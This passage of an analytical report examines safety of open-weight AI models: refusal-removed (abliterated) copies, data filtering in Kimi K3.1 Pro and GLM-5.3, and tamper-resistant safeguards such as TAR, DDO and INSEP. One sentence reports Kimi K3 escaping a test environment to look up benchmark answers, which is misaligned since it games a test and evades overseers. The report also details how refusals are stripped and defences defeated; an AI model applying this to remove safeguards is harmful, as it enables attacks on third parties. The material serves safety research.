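The ceiling has become more important as open-weight models have improved. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year, which would bring them to a similar level by about the middle of 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Z.AI's GLM-5.2 as only a few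 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta judged that the hosted Muse Spark had probably reached its own "high risk" category before safeguards, which fits the same trend, although Meta's and OpenAI's categories are not identical.

### Refusal-removed copies of gpt-oss

Abliterated copies appeared quickly. Before the end of August 2025, huihui-ai, whose models other accounts copied most, had put an abliterated gpt-oss-20b on Hugging Face. OpenAI had run its worst-case training only on the larger model, reasoning that it was more capable. That makes sense for estimating the greatest possible harm, but the smaller model is the one most people can run at home.

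OpenAI is not known to have objected to these copies. It chose a licence that allows people to make and share them, and it wrote in the model card that the ability to modify open models was "one of the most useful properties" they have. It also told businesses that they might need to add their own safeguards. This suggests that OpenAI foresaw the copies and accepted them, at least for a model it had judged below High, though it did not promise to accept them for a more dangerous one.

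### Which developers test modified versions

Researchers and official bodies took up the idea of worst-case testing. The UK AI Security Institute recommends such tests for open-weight models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment. Tse and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper in their own framework.

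Published examples from developers are much rarer. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular model families released by October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six of the organisations reported paying at least some attention to safety when choosing training data, but only OpenAI reported testing a modified version of its model. Thinking Machines reported a similar test for Inkling in 2026.

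| Developer | Model | Published test of a modified version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Yes: refusals removed, then training in biology and hacking |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling (2026) | Yes: trained to comply with harmful requests |
| Google | Gemma 4 (2026) | None mentioned in the report's safety section |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (2025) | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek | R1 (2025) | None mentioned |
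| Z.AI | GLM-4.5 (2025) | None mentioned |
| Meta | Llama 3 (2024) | Wallace and colleagues describe only tests of the released version |
| Mistral | No model surveyed | Not established |

A company may run a test without publishing it, so "none mentioned" does not mean that no test took place. The entries for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI describe models from 2025. All three companies have since released stronger models, and their testing practices may have changed.

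The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says Google did all its safety testing "without safety filters" and found few violations of its policies. This refers to separate filters, so the model could still refuse requests. The result is useful to a business that runs Gemma 4 as released, but it doesn't show how an abliterated copy would behave. Google also writes that Gemma 4 went through the same rigorous evaluations as its closed Gemini models, but that doesn't answer the question either, because outsiders can't edit Gemini's weights.

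OpenAI later built another pair of open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, on top of gpt-oss. Whether it repeated the worst-case tests for them is unclear.

Cost may explain part of the slow uptake. OpenAI used its own advanced training system and simulated an attacker with a large budget, which many smaller developers could not afford to copy. But the cheapest part of the exercise, testing versions of gpt-oss with only their refusals removed, was also among the most informative. According to the model card, these versions could answer questions about every stage of creating a biological threat. Any developer could abliterate its own model for a few dollars and repeat its usual tests on the result. This would not reveal the worst case, but it would show which capabilities the refusals had masked.

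Incentives are probably a bigger obstacle. A bad result could delay a launch or embarrass the company, and a developer can avoid that risk by not running the test. No common standard requires it. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *can open weight models ever be safe*, each developer decides whether to release open weights solely on its own judgement. Casper and colleagues add that without common tests of modified models, developers have a reason to rely on superficial safeguards, which look good in an evaluation of the released version but disappear once somebody edits the weights.

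## Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving cyberattack material out of training

Testing a misused version of a model shows its developer what abliterated copies will be able to do, but it doesn't remove the ability. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot tried to reduce that ability by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the later training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It then published a comparison with a version trained on that material. On Moonshot's hacking test, the unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent and the released model 81 percent. The released model was still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous open-weight model, Kimi K3, which had scored 33.3 percent.

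### What Moonshot removed and how it tested the result

Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. Moonshot had already trained K3 on a very large collection of text and code, and then trained it much further, mostly by reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the security work. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this extra training. It traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data (mid-training comes between initial training and reinforcement learning) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the inclusion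 of security tasks in its training.

The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs many web servers. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to write an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to run any command the attacker chooses. The software's built-in defences stay on.

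The 90.5 percent figure is for an internal version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot did not release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's score for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | Tasks solved, if the test had 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% | 19 |
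| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is a guess based on 21 tasks, the smallest number that produces all four percentages. Neither Constantin nor Maier gives the actual number. If it is 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with filtering, which could be chance. If it is 42, the model solved four fewer, which is still a small difference. The drop would be much stronger evidence if the test had several hundred tasks.

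### Why missing knowledge is different from refusal

Abliteration adds no knowledge, so a model that never learned to write exploits would stop refusing requests for them after the edit but would write them badly. Someone would have to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt or through further training.

Adding missing knowledge to a model takes more work than removing its refusals. Heretic removes refusals in much the same way from any developer's chat model, and the person running it needs no knowledge of chemistry or computer security. No equivalent tool adds knowledge of virology to a model that lacks it. An attacker has to find good material on the subject and know enough to recognise it.

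*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the main controlled study of data filtering, tested how long such a gap lasts. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents relevant to biological threats. They used a list of keywords and then a small classifier to find those documents. The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

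The team then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models resisted substantially, and by the team's measure did more than ten times better than models with earlier kinds of protection, which developers add after the main training. This is an unusually good result for a safeguard on open weights, and further training is a stronger attack than abliteration.

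The filter gave much less protection when the team put the missing information in the prompt, and connecting the model to a search engine could have a similar effect. But an attacker still has to find the right papers, and a model with no background in a subject may misread them.

Casper and O'Brien are also the first two names on the 2026 review that judged filtering capable of lasting protection, so the review is not independent of their experiment. Other researchers have since found something similar. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other subjects than removing whole documents, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. In the largest models, filtering set back learning about medicine as much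 as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

Both studies used models far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The trend Rathi and Radford found suggests that size alone should not make filtering fail. The subject may matter more, because biology and medicine depend heavily on facts that have to be in the training data, whereas hacking depends more on coding skill, which a model can learn from ordinary programming.

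### What a drop of 9.5 points shows

K3.1 Pro is the most prominent test so far of filtering cyberattack material out of training data, and the filtering had a much weaker effect than it has in biology. The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points without the filter, from 33.3 to 90.5, and by 47.7 points with it. The filter therefore prevented about one sixth of the improvement.

The filter may have missed much of the security material, in which case a better one would achieve more. Or general coding practice may teach most of the skills a model needs to write exploits, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out why a program crashes, and trying again after a failure. Moonshot's figures don't show which explanation is right. The second would be worse news, because a developer could then reduce the model's hacking ability much further only by making it worse at programming, which is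 a large part of what customers want from it.

Moonshot also began filtering later than *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the data before its models had learned anything. Moonshot started with a model that could already solve a third of the tasks, and Maier's account does not mention any filtering of K3's pretraining data. Removing cyberattack material from that data would have meant training a new base model, which would have cost far more.

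The test is also unlikely to show much effect from filtering, because the model receives the source code and a hint, which give it much of the information it needs. The filtered biology models did best in that situation. The flaws were also recent, so few models could have answered from memory, even without filtering. Requiring the model to find the flaw without a hint might have shown a larger gap.

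Allowing three attempts may also hide part of the effect. If every attempt at every task were independent and had the same chance of success, the unfiltered version would succeed on about 54 percent of single attempts and the released one on about 43 percent, a gap of nearly 12 points. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but they show that the filtering could matter more to an attacker who gets one try at a live system than to one who can keep trying on a private copy of the software.

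Harder tasks than Moonshot's would have been more informative. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government tests of K3 included 41 tasks on flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 never got its own code to run, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, so those were evidently easier. If Moonshot ran both versions of K3.1 Pro on the V8 tasks, it would learn whether its filter weakens the model on tasks where few other models can help an attacker.

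It is also unclear how exact the comparison is, because AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the unfiltered model only as a "similar version", which may have differed from the released one in other ways. Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the figures. If it had reported only the 81 percent, or only that it had removed dangerous data, outsiders could not have judged what the removal achieved.

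### Getting the missing skill back

Anyone with the weights can train K3.1 Pro on security tasks, and Moonshot's unfiltered version is good evidence that this would work, but the training would be expensive. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a model of this size takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory, and training it takes much more hardware than running it. A government or a large criminal group might be able to do it. Most people who download abliterated models could run K3.1 Pro only through a company that rents out the hardware.

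Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November, and a week later Audnai's "unrestricted" version was already on Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker does not say how Audnai made this version or how well it hacks. Audnai may have only removed the model's refusals, or it may also have trained the model on security tasks.

Audnai may have had few refusals to remove. According to TechInformed, the British and American agencies found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks during their tests. If K3.1 Pro behaves the same way, abliteration makes little difference to its usefulness for hacking, and the filter matters more than the refusals.

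Filtering out cyberattack material also makes a model less useful to defenders, who have no quick way to restore the missing skills. A security team can abliterate a model in minutes if it refuses to discuss malicious code, but that doesn't help if the model understands such code poorly. The analysts who used GLM 5.2 to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face needed a model that would cooperate and could follow what the attacker had done.

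Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention, AsiaOne reports. The released model still scored 81 percent, so defenders have probably lost little from the filtering, but it has probably not protected them much either.

### Moonshot's reasons

Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that it also said K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that cyber abilities should spread gradually. AsiaOne, Constantin and Maier do not list people removing refusals among Moonshot's reasons.

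K3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence that abliterated models changed how developers train. Moonshot may well have had such models in mind, since a company that expected refusals to last would have had less need to filter its training data. But it could equally have been worried about jailbreaks, or about how little K3 refused even without a jailbreak.

Politics may also have played a part. A week before the announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Moonshot had probably begun filtering by then, since it needed time to train and test the model, but it may have expected such rules. It was also under pressure abroad. Constantin notes that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a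 benchmark's answers online.

On Moonshot's test, the released K3.1 Pro scored just below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it. The filter thus did roughly what Moonshot had promised, which was to keep K3.1 Pro from being better at cyberattacks than V4.1-Flash. That aim is narrower than making the model safe. It relies on a form of the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI made for gpt-oss, and it has the same weakness.

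Comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models can also understate its risk. A closed model may be better at hacking, but its developer controls access, so an attacker can't count on using that ability as they can with K3.1 Pro. An open-weight model could therefore trail the closed ones on every test and still be the most capable system many attackers can freely use.

### GLM-5.3 and the opposite choice

Two months earlier, Z.AI had trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in the skills Moonshot later tried to limit. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. As with K3.1 Pro, the gains came from further training of an existing base model, according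 to a Chinese report on the launch, *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026).

Z.AI relied on safeguards and a delay. 杨 reports that before publishing the weights, it planned to limit the model's potential for attacks as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. It released them on 28 August, after two more weeks of safety evaluation. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) explains that the licence lets people modify the model and use it commercially. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, so nearly everyone who might abliterate the model is exempt.

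Z.AI's safeguards had three layers: screening requests to its own service, checking the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, reports that Z.AI said in August that only the model's own training would still work after it opened the weights. This was true of unmodified copies, but abliteration removes that layer too.

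On 29 September Anthropic published a study of GLM-5.3 by Fasano and colleagues. The model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, after the researchers had removed its restrictions, it complied with every harmful request. Better refusal training could have made the model less willing to comply, until someone removed that training, but would not have reduced its ability to write exploits.

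GLM-5.3's 12 percent success rate was close to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. 证券时报 reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. The test was ExploitBench, which the government agencies also used for K3, and 410 may mean ten attempts at each of the same 41 flaws. If so, the 50 successes could come from a few flaws that GLM-5.3 exploited repeatedly, and the rate would not mean that it can exploit one browser flaw in eight.

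Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. Its conclusion that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious attackers can do therefore deserves some caution. Twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports the finding about its abilities. Fasano and colleagues mention this assessment and also accept that the same abilities can help defenders.

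Z.AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the study. 证券时报 covered the study the next day and included the company's August account of its safeguards, but no new statement. At the launch, Z.AI had said it wanted advanced cyber-defence tools to be available to open-source developers and small security teams, and objected to a few closed-model companies controlling them, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

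GLM's developer also had a commercial reason to keep security material in its training data. By mid-September, according to 证券时报, 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products or work, and cybersecurity had become the first specialised market in which GLM-5.3 earned substantial revenue. Filtering out that material would have made the model less useful to those customers. Moonshot was selling K3.1 Pro mainly on its coding, so filtering put less of its revenue at risk.

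*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that by early October, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of such a link is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

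## Safeguards designed to survive changes to the weights

Moonshot left cyberattack material out of training so that its model would be less capable of attacks even without refusals. Tamper-resistant safeguards are instead meant to stop people from making a useful copy of a model that doesn't refuse, or at least to make this harder. Researchers have proposed dozens of these safeguards, and some make abliteration harder. None has withstood the full range of attacks that people can run on a downloaded model, and there is no public sign that any major open-weight developer has released a model with one.

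*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who adds a safeguard and publishes the weights, and an attacker who then changes them on a limited budget, such as a few hundred steps of further training. It defines the safeguard as tamper-resistant if the changed model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks. The definition excludes attackers who could spend a large share of the original training cost, because they could train their own model without a safeguard.

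A developer could meet this definition by overwriting the weights with random noise, since no attacker could get anything harmful out of the result. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore also require the model to stay useful. To see why a test has to measure both resistance to tampering and usefulness, suppose that a model scores 70 percent on a four-choice exam, where guessing scores 25 percent, and that an attacker spends a day trying to remove its refusals.

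| Version | Exam score as released | Harmful requests answered after the attack | Exam score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70% | 90% | 69% |
| Weights overwritten with noise | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Safeguard that keeps refusals working | 68% | 30% | 66% |
| Safeguard that ruins an attacked copy | 68% | 90% | 30% |

The released model's exam score shows how much a safeguard reduces its usefulness to ordinary users, and the score after the attack shows how capable a model the attacker gets. Judging safeguards only by responses to harmful requests would favor a model that outputs noise, which is useless to everybody. It would also rule out the safeguard that ruins an attacked copy, even though that safeguard leaves the attacker with a model that does little better than guessing.

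Both problems occur in real tests. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, note that automatic judges count gibberish, evasive and off-topic replies as safe, so a broken model can look well defended. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran into the opposite problem in *TamperBench*, a set of standard tests for tampering. When they selected an attack for compliance alone, regardless of damage to the model, one Qwen model's score on a hard knowledge exam fell from 59 to 18 percent. The model then complied with harmful requests but may have been too damaged to be much help. For their main results, the team counted only attacks that lowered a model's exam score by no more than a tenth.

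### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues called their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who trains the model further for harmful purposes. The developer then adjusts the original weights to make the attack less effective. A second training goal keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were.

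TAR's first results on dangerous knowledge were strong. An undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 70.5 percent of questions related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25 percent. After the team attacked the TAR version in 26 ways, it scored 35.2 percent on average. Models defended with four other methods scored between 61 and 66 percent. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3 to 54.7 percent even before any attack. Versions protecting against chemical weapons and hacking knowledge also lost general knowledge, and the three versions lost an average of 10.6 points.

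TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal, which is what abliteration removes. After further training, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 72.5 percent of the time with the ordinary Llama model and 63.9 percent with the TAR version. The TAR version was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

Other teams have since tested TAR, and it did worse than in the original paper. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 models, five of which had published defences. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while leaving the model largely as capable as before. TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score for its Llama model from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the defended model scored about 18 percent on the knowledge exam before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Eight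 points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how long it took to reteach defended models about biological threats. In the slowest of five versions of the attack, TAR lasted more than 500 steps. In the other four, the model was answering more than 60 percent of the questions after an average of 66 to 126 steps. RMU, an older method of removing knowledge, lasted 23 to 40 steps in those four versions. TAR therefore made those attacks take two or three times as long as RMU did, far less than the original TAR paper suggested.

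These were mostly tests of further training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether defences of this kind also stop abliteration. They argue that the defences rest on the mistaken assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. A large model has usually learned much harmful material already, and its refusals keep users from getting it.

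TAR made abliteration less successful than on an undefended model, though the size of the benefit varied widely between experiments. The model with TAR again scored much lower on general knowledge, at 47.4 percent compared with 68.0 percent for the undefended model.

They also tested SEAM, a defence that, like the last safeguard in the invented example, is meant to ruin the model if anyone trains it to be harmful. SEAM models answered at most 2 percent of harmful requests before abliteration and between 73 and 96 percent afterwards, depending on the set of requests. The edit lowered their general knowledge scores by only 1.5 points, so it did not trigger the damage SEAM is meant to cause. The rates after abliteration somewhat overstate how often a single edited copy would comply, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of many edited versions answered it.

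### Safety training from the start

Developers usually teach a model to refuse near the end of training. If they taught it about safety throughout, refusal might depend on more of the model and be harder to remove. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested this idea on SmolLM2, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Other researchers had already trained several versions of the model on different mixtures of data. The simplest used the raw text, and another used only text that a classifier had rated safe. Later versions added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary material, labels marking harmful content, and example conversations in which the model refuses. The final version combined all of these.

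Agnihotri and colleagues made abliterated copies of six of these versions and four ordinary models. They tested the originals and copies, 20 systems in all, on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and used an OpenAI model to classify each response as a refusal or not. To check the classifications, two people labelled the responses to 10 of the prompts. They agreed on 195 of 200 labels, and the model's counts closely matched theirs.

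The version with every ingredient still refused most harmful prompts after abliteration, and its refusal rate fell less than any other version's. The version trained on safe text and rewritten passages, without labels or refusal examples, refused more harmful prompts than any other version before abliteration but answered many of them afterwards. A developer that tested only the released model would have picked it as the safest.

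The paper concludes that training on refusals alone is easy to undo, but this is less certain because none of the six versions used refusal training by itself. Every version with refusal examples also had filtered text and rewritten passages.

A more serious reason to doubt the good result is that the edit used in this study was probably weak, at least for some models, and the full recipe might not survive a stronger one. The edit had no effect on Alibaba's Qwen3, yet other researchers have abliterated an undefended Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, after which it complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests. Agnihotri and colleagues also recorded only whether a system refused, not how capable it was before or after the edit, so the study tests only one of the two parts of tamper resistance.

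Casper and colleagues are less hopeful about this approach, because they read the research as showing that careful choice of training data does not give a model a lasting tendency to refuse. Safety training throughout the training process would also be expensive, because a developer can't add it to a finished model.

### Defences aimed at refusal removal

Abliterating a model requires finding the part of its internal activity that refusal depends on. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) presents a method, DDO, designed to mislead that search. It alters a few little-used parts of the network so that harmful requests set off a strong false signal. The removal tool then deletes this decoy, and the real refusal keeps working.

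One run of DDO takes about two minutes on a single graphics card, compared with 1 to 15 hours for defences that retrain the model, but a developer needs several runs to find good settings for each new model.

Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with defences that other researchers built by retraining, including ReFAT, LAT, Circuit Breakers and RepBend. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. "Harmless requests answered" covers requests that only look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process.

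| Defence | General knowledge | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered after standard abliteration | Harmful requests answered after Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 94.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| ReFAT | 67.2% | 60.4% | 4.4% | 85.3% |
| LAT | 67.8% | 20.8% | 6.8% | 82.3% |
| Circuit Breakers | 67.6% | 95.6% | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| RepBend | 64.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| DDO | 66.8% | 91.6% | 1.8% | 18.0% |

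ReFAT and LAT scored well against standard abliteration but gave almost no protection against Heretic, the automated tool that Meta's notice was about. A developer who tested them only against the standard method would have greatly overestimated them. LAT also scored well partly because models trained with it refused nearly everything that looked suspicious.

DDO did well against both attacks, with fairly small drawbacks for ordinary users. The model's general knowledge score fell by 1.3 points, its conversation score fell from 7.89 to 7.38 out of 10, and it refused a few more harmless requests. An extra repair step raised the share of harmless requests it answered to 99.2 percent, but Heretic then succeeded 22.3 percent of the time. In five other model families, DDO kept compliance below 10 percent after standard abliteration. The Heretic result comes only from the Llama model.

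The attacker did much better when allowed to repeat the attack. Muhamed and colleagues let the attacker study the defended Llama model again after each edit and try to remove any remaining refusal, for up to eight rounds. In the worst round, DDO let through 65 percent of harmful requests, RepBend 58 percent, ReFAT 60 percent and Circuit Breakers 75 percent. The repeated edits also made the model worse, and by the eighth round the DDO model's conversation score had dropped to 5.82.

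The 65 percent and 18 percent figures come from different versions of DDO. The version in the table uses one kind of decoy, while the version tested against the persistent attacker uses eight. Using more kinds helps against broader attacks but weakens the defence against simple ones. In one comparison, a simple attack succeeded 10 percent of the time against one kind of decoy and 27 percent against four. A developer would have to choose which kind of attack to prepare for, and an attacker could inspect the published file before choosing an attack.

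Muhamed and colleagues did not test DDO against further training, which people have used to remove refusals since before abliteration existed. They reason that most people who uncensor models use ready-made tools that need no training. That is increasingly true, but a defence that stopped those tools would give people a reason to go back to training. There is evidence that protection against abliteration does not carry over to further training. ReFAT was designed to survive refusal removal, but it was among the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tampered with successfully, mostly by further training. Kuo and colleagues found the same gap in their own defence, ART, which cut the success rate of abliteration from 99 to 65 percent but left that of further training unchanged at about 77 percent.

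The other case is an attacker who has a copy of the model from before DDO. Muhamed and colleagues assume that no attacker has one, and they suggest that hubs as well as developers could apply the method. It would rarely help for a hub to do so. If Hugging Face added decoys to its copies of Llama 3, anyone could still abliterate one of the many unprotected copies that already exist. The defence makes sense only for a model that has never been public, so the original developer would have to apply it before release.

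*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) proposes disguising the refusal signal instead of adding a decoy. On a Llama model, this raised refusals after abliteration by about 2 points. On a Gemma model, it raised them by 14.7 points, but the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same, and the model lost more of its ordinary ability.

INSEP, a method from Brugere and colleagues, trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike where a removal tool would search, while the model still refuses the harmful ones. They compared seven defences on eight models, and INSEP ranked first. The comparison is unusually broad, and they measured whether answers were coherent and direct as well as whether they were harmful. But they devised the combined score used for the ranking, and they did not test DDO or further training.

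### Who has shipped one

None of these defences seems to have reached the models that people download, though the best evidence is indirect. Casper and colleagues found that few developers publish tests of tampering, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents tools for measuring what models can do once their safeguards are removed, reaches a similar conclusion. A developer that had built a tamper-resistant model would have good reason to test it and publish the result.

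Developers' statements also suggest this. OpenAI and Thinking Machines openly treated trained refusals as removable, while Meta and Z.AI described safety training but no protection against changes to the weights. Nothing comparable to TAR or DDO is known at Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral or Moonshot either.

A developer could have added such a defence without announcing it. If many had, newer models should resist abliteration better than older ones. But in November 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared newer and older releases from four model families and found that abliteration had not become uniformly harder.

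Most of this research comes from outside the companies that publish weights. TAR came from several universities, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the security company Gray Swan AI. The SmolLM2 study came from universities and research institutes in Germany, India and the United States, with support from the German Research Foundation. DDO came from Carnegie Mellon University, and its lead author held a doctoral fellowship from Amazon, the closest any of these three projects comes to funding from a large AI company. Brugere and colleagues work at the bank JPMorgan Chase.

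Developers have understandable reasons not to adopt these safeguards. TAR reduces a model's general knowledge, which would make the model uncompetitive. Defences against further training can also hinder legitimate customers, who often choose open weights so they can train the model on their own data. Rosati and colleagues devised a defence that slows down all further training, useful or harmful, which would be hard to accept for a company that advertises customisation as an advantage.

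These objections are much weaker for DDO, which reduces a model's ability only slightly and takes minutes to apply. Perhaps nobody has adopted it because it is new, but ReFAT, which also defends against refusal removal, dates from 2024. Developers may see little to gain, because a tamper-resistant safeguard mostly protects third parties, while the developer bears its drawbacks and may be embarrassed when somebody breaks it.

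### What researchers think is missing

Casper and colleagues, who include staff of Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute as well as academics, list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Several of these problems explain why defences keep failing once other people have the weights.

One limitation is that each defence trains against a narrow set of attacks. TAR, for example, simulated further training but not abliteration. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a more varied mix of attacks, running the defensive training for longer, or starting it during pretraining. They also accept that there may be a basic limit to how deeply any method applied after pretraining can remove what a model has learned.

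People also merge or compress models for ordinary reasons. Either change can weaken a model's safety, but researchers have not yet studied these changes as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Most of the uncensored models on Hugging Face are compressed copies, so a safeguard that worked in the original file but failed in the compressed version would protect few people who run models at home.

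Researchers also lack an agreed measure of an attacker's effort. They count training steps, words of training text, computing power or working time, and the choice can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, a safeguard that survives 5,000 steps delays an attacker by less than an afternoon. Good training material may be harder to get than computing power, but they say nobody knows how much of an obstacle this is.

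Another proposed safeguard is to teach a model false information about a dangerous procedure, so that a copy without refusals would confidently give instructions that don't work. Current methods for this are unreliable. The false belief may not carry over to a differently worded question, or it may spread to related subjects where the model should be accurate.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

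The pessimistic argument is that any defence in a public file will eventually be broken. The developer has one chance to build the defence, before release, and can't repair the copies that people have downloaded. An attacker can study the file for as long as they like, make unlimited attempts in private and use tools that did not exist when the developer chose the defence.

Rosati and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of defences that slow further training, an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore normal speed with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. Their own defence belongs to this class, and they conclude that researchers will need a different kind of method. The proof doesn't cover direct edits to the weights, so it doesn't rule out a defence like DDO, but the attacks on DDO suggest that a patient attacker can defeat it too.

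Casper and colleagues hope only to make the attack difficult enough to matter. Locks and passwords are useful in the same way, but the comparison is weaker for model weights because one person can break the safeguard for everybody. If a defence raised the cost of abliterating a large model from $5 to $5,000, few curious individuals would pay it, but one determined uploader might. If 10,000 people then downloaded the result, the cost would be 50 cents each.

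So making abliteration harder does little to keep a popular model's refusals in place for long, but it can still help, for instance by giving defenders more time. If abliterating Gemma 4 had taken a month instead of 90 minutes, security teams could have used the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had an unrestricted version. Staged release also gives defenders a head start, and a safeguard that lasted a few weeks would extend that head start past the day the weights went public.

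Tamper resistance can also help businesses that accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on their own harmless data. Rosati and colleagues treat preventing such accidents as a separate problem from stopping a motivated attacker, and it looks easier. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a defence called CRL reduced average harmfulness after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26, though it made no difference against deliberate attacks.

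A defence that stopped the automatic tools would also reduce the number of people able to make abliterated models, because many of Heretic's users probably could not do the work by hand. The benefit would last until somebody updated the tool. If every developer used the same defence, a single update might defeat it in all their models.

Cost should matter most for the largest models, where each attempt needs expensive hardware, but nobody has shown that the defences work on models that large. The main tests of TAR, DDO and INSEP used models with at most 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

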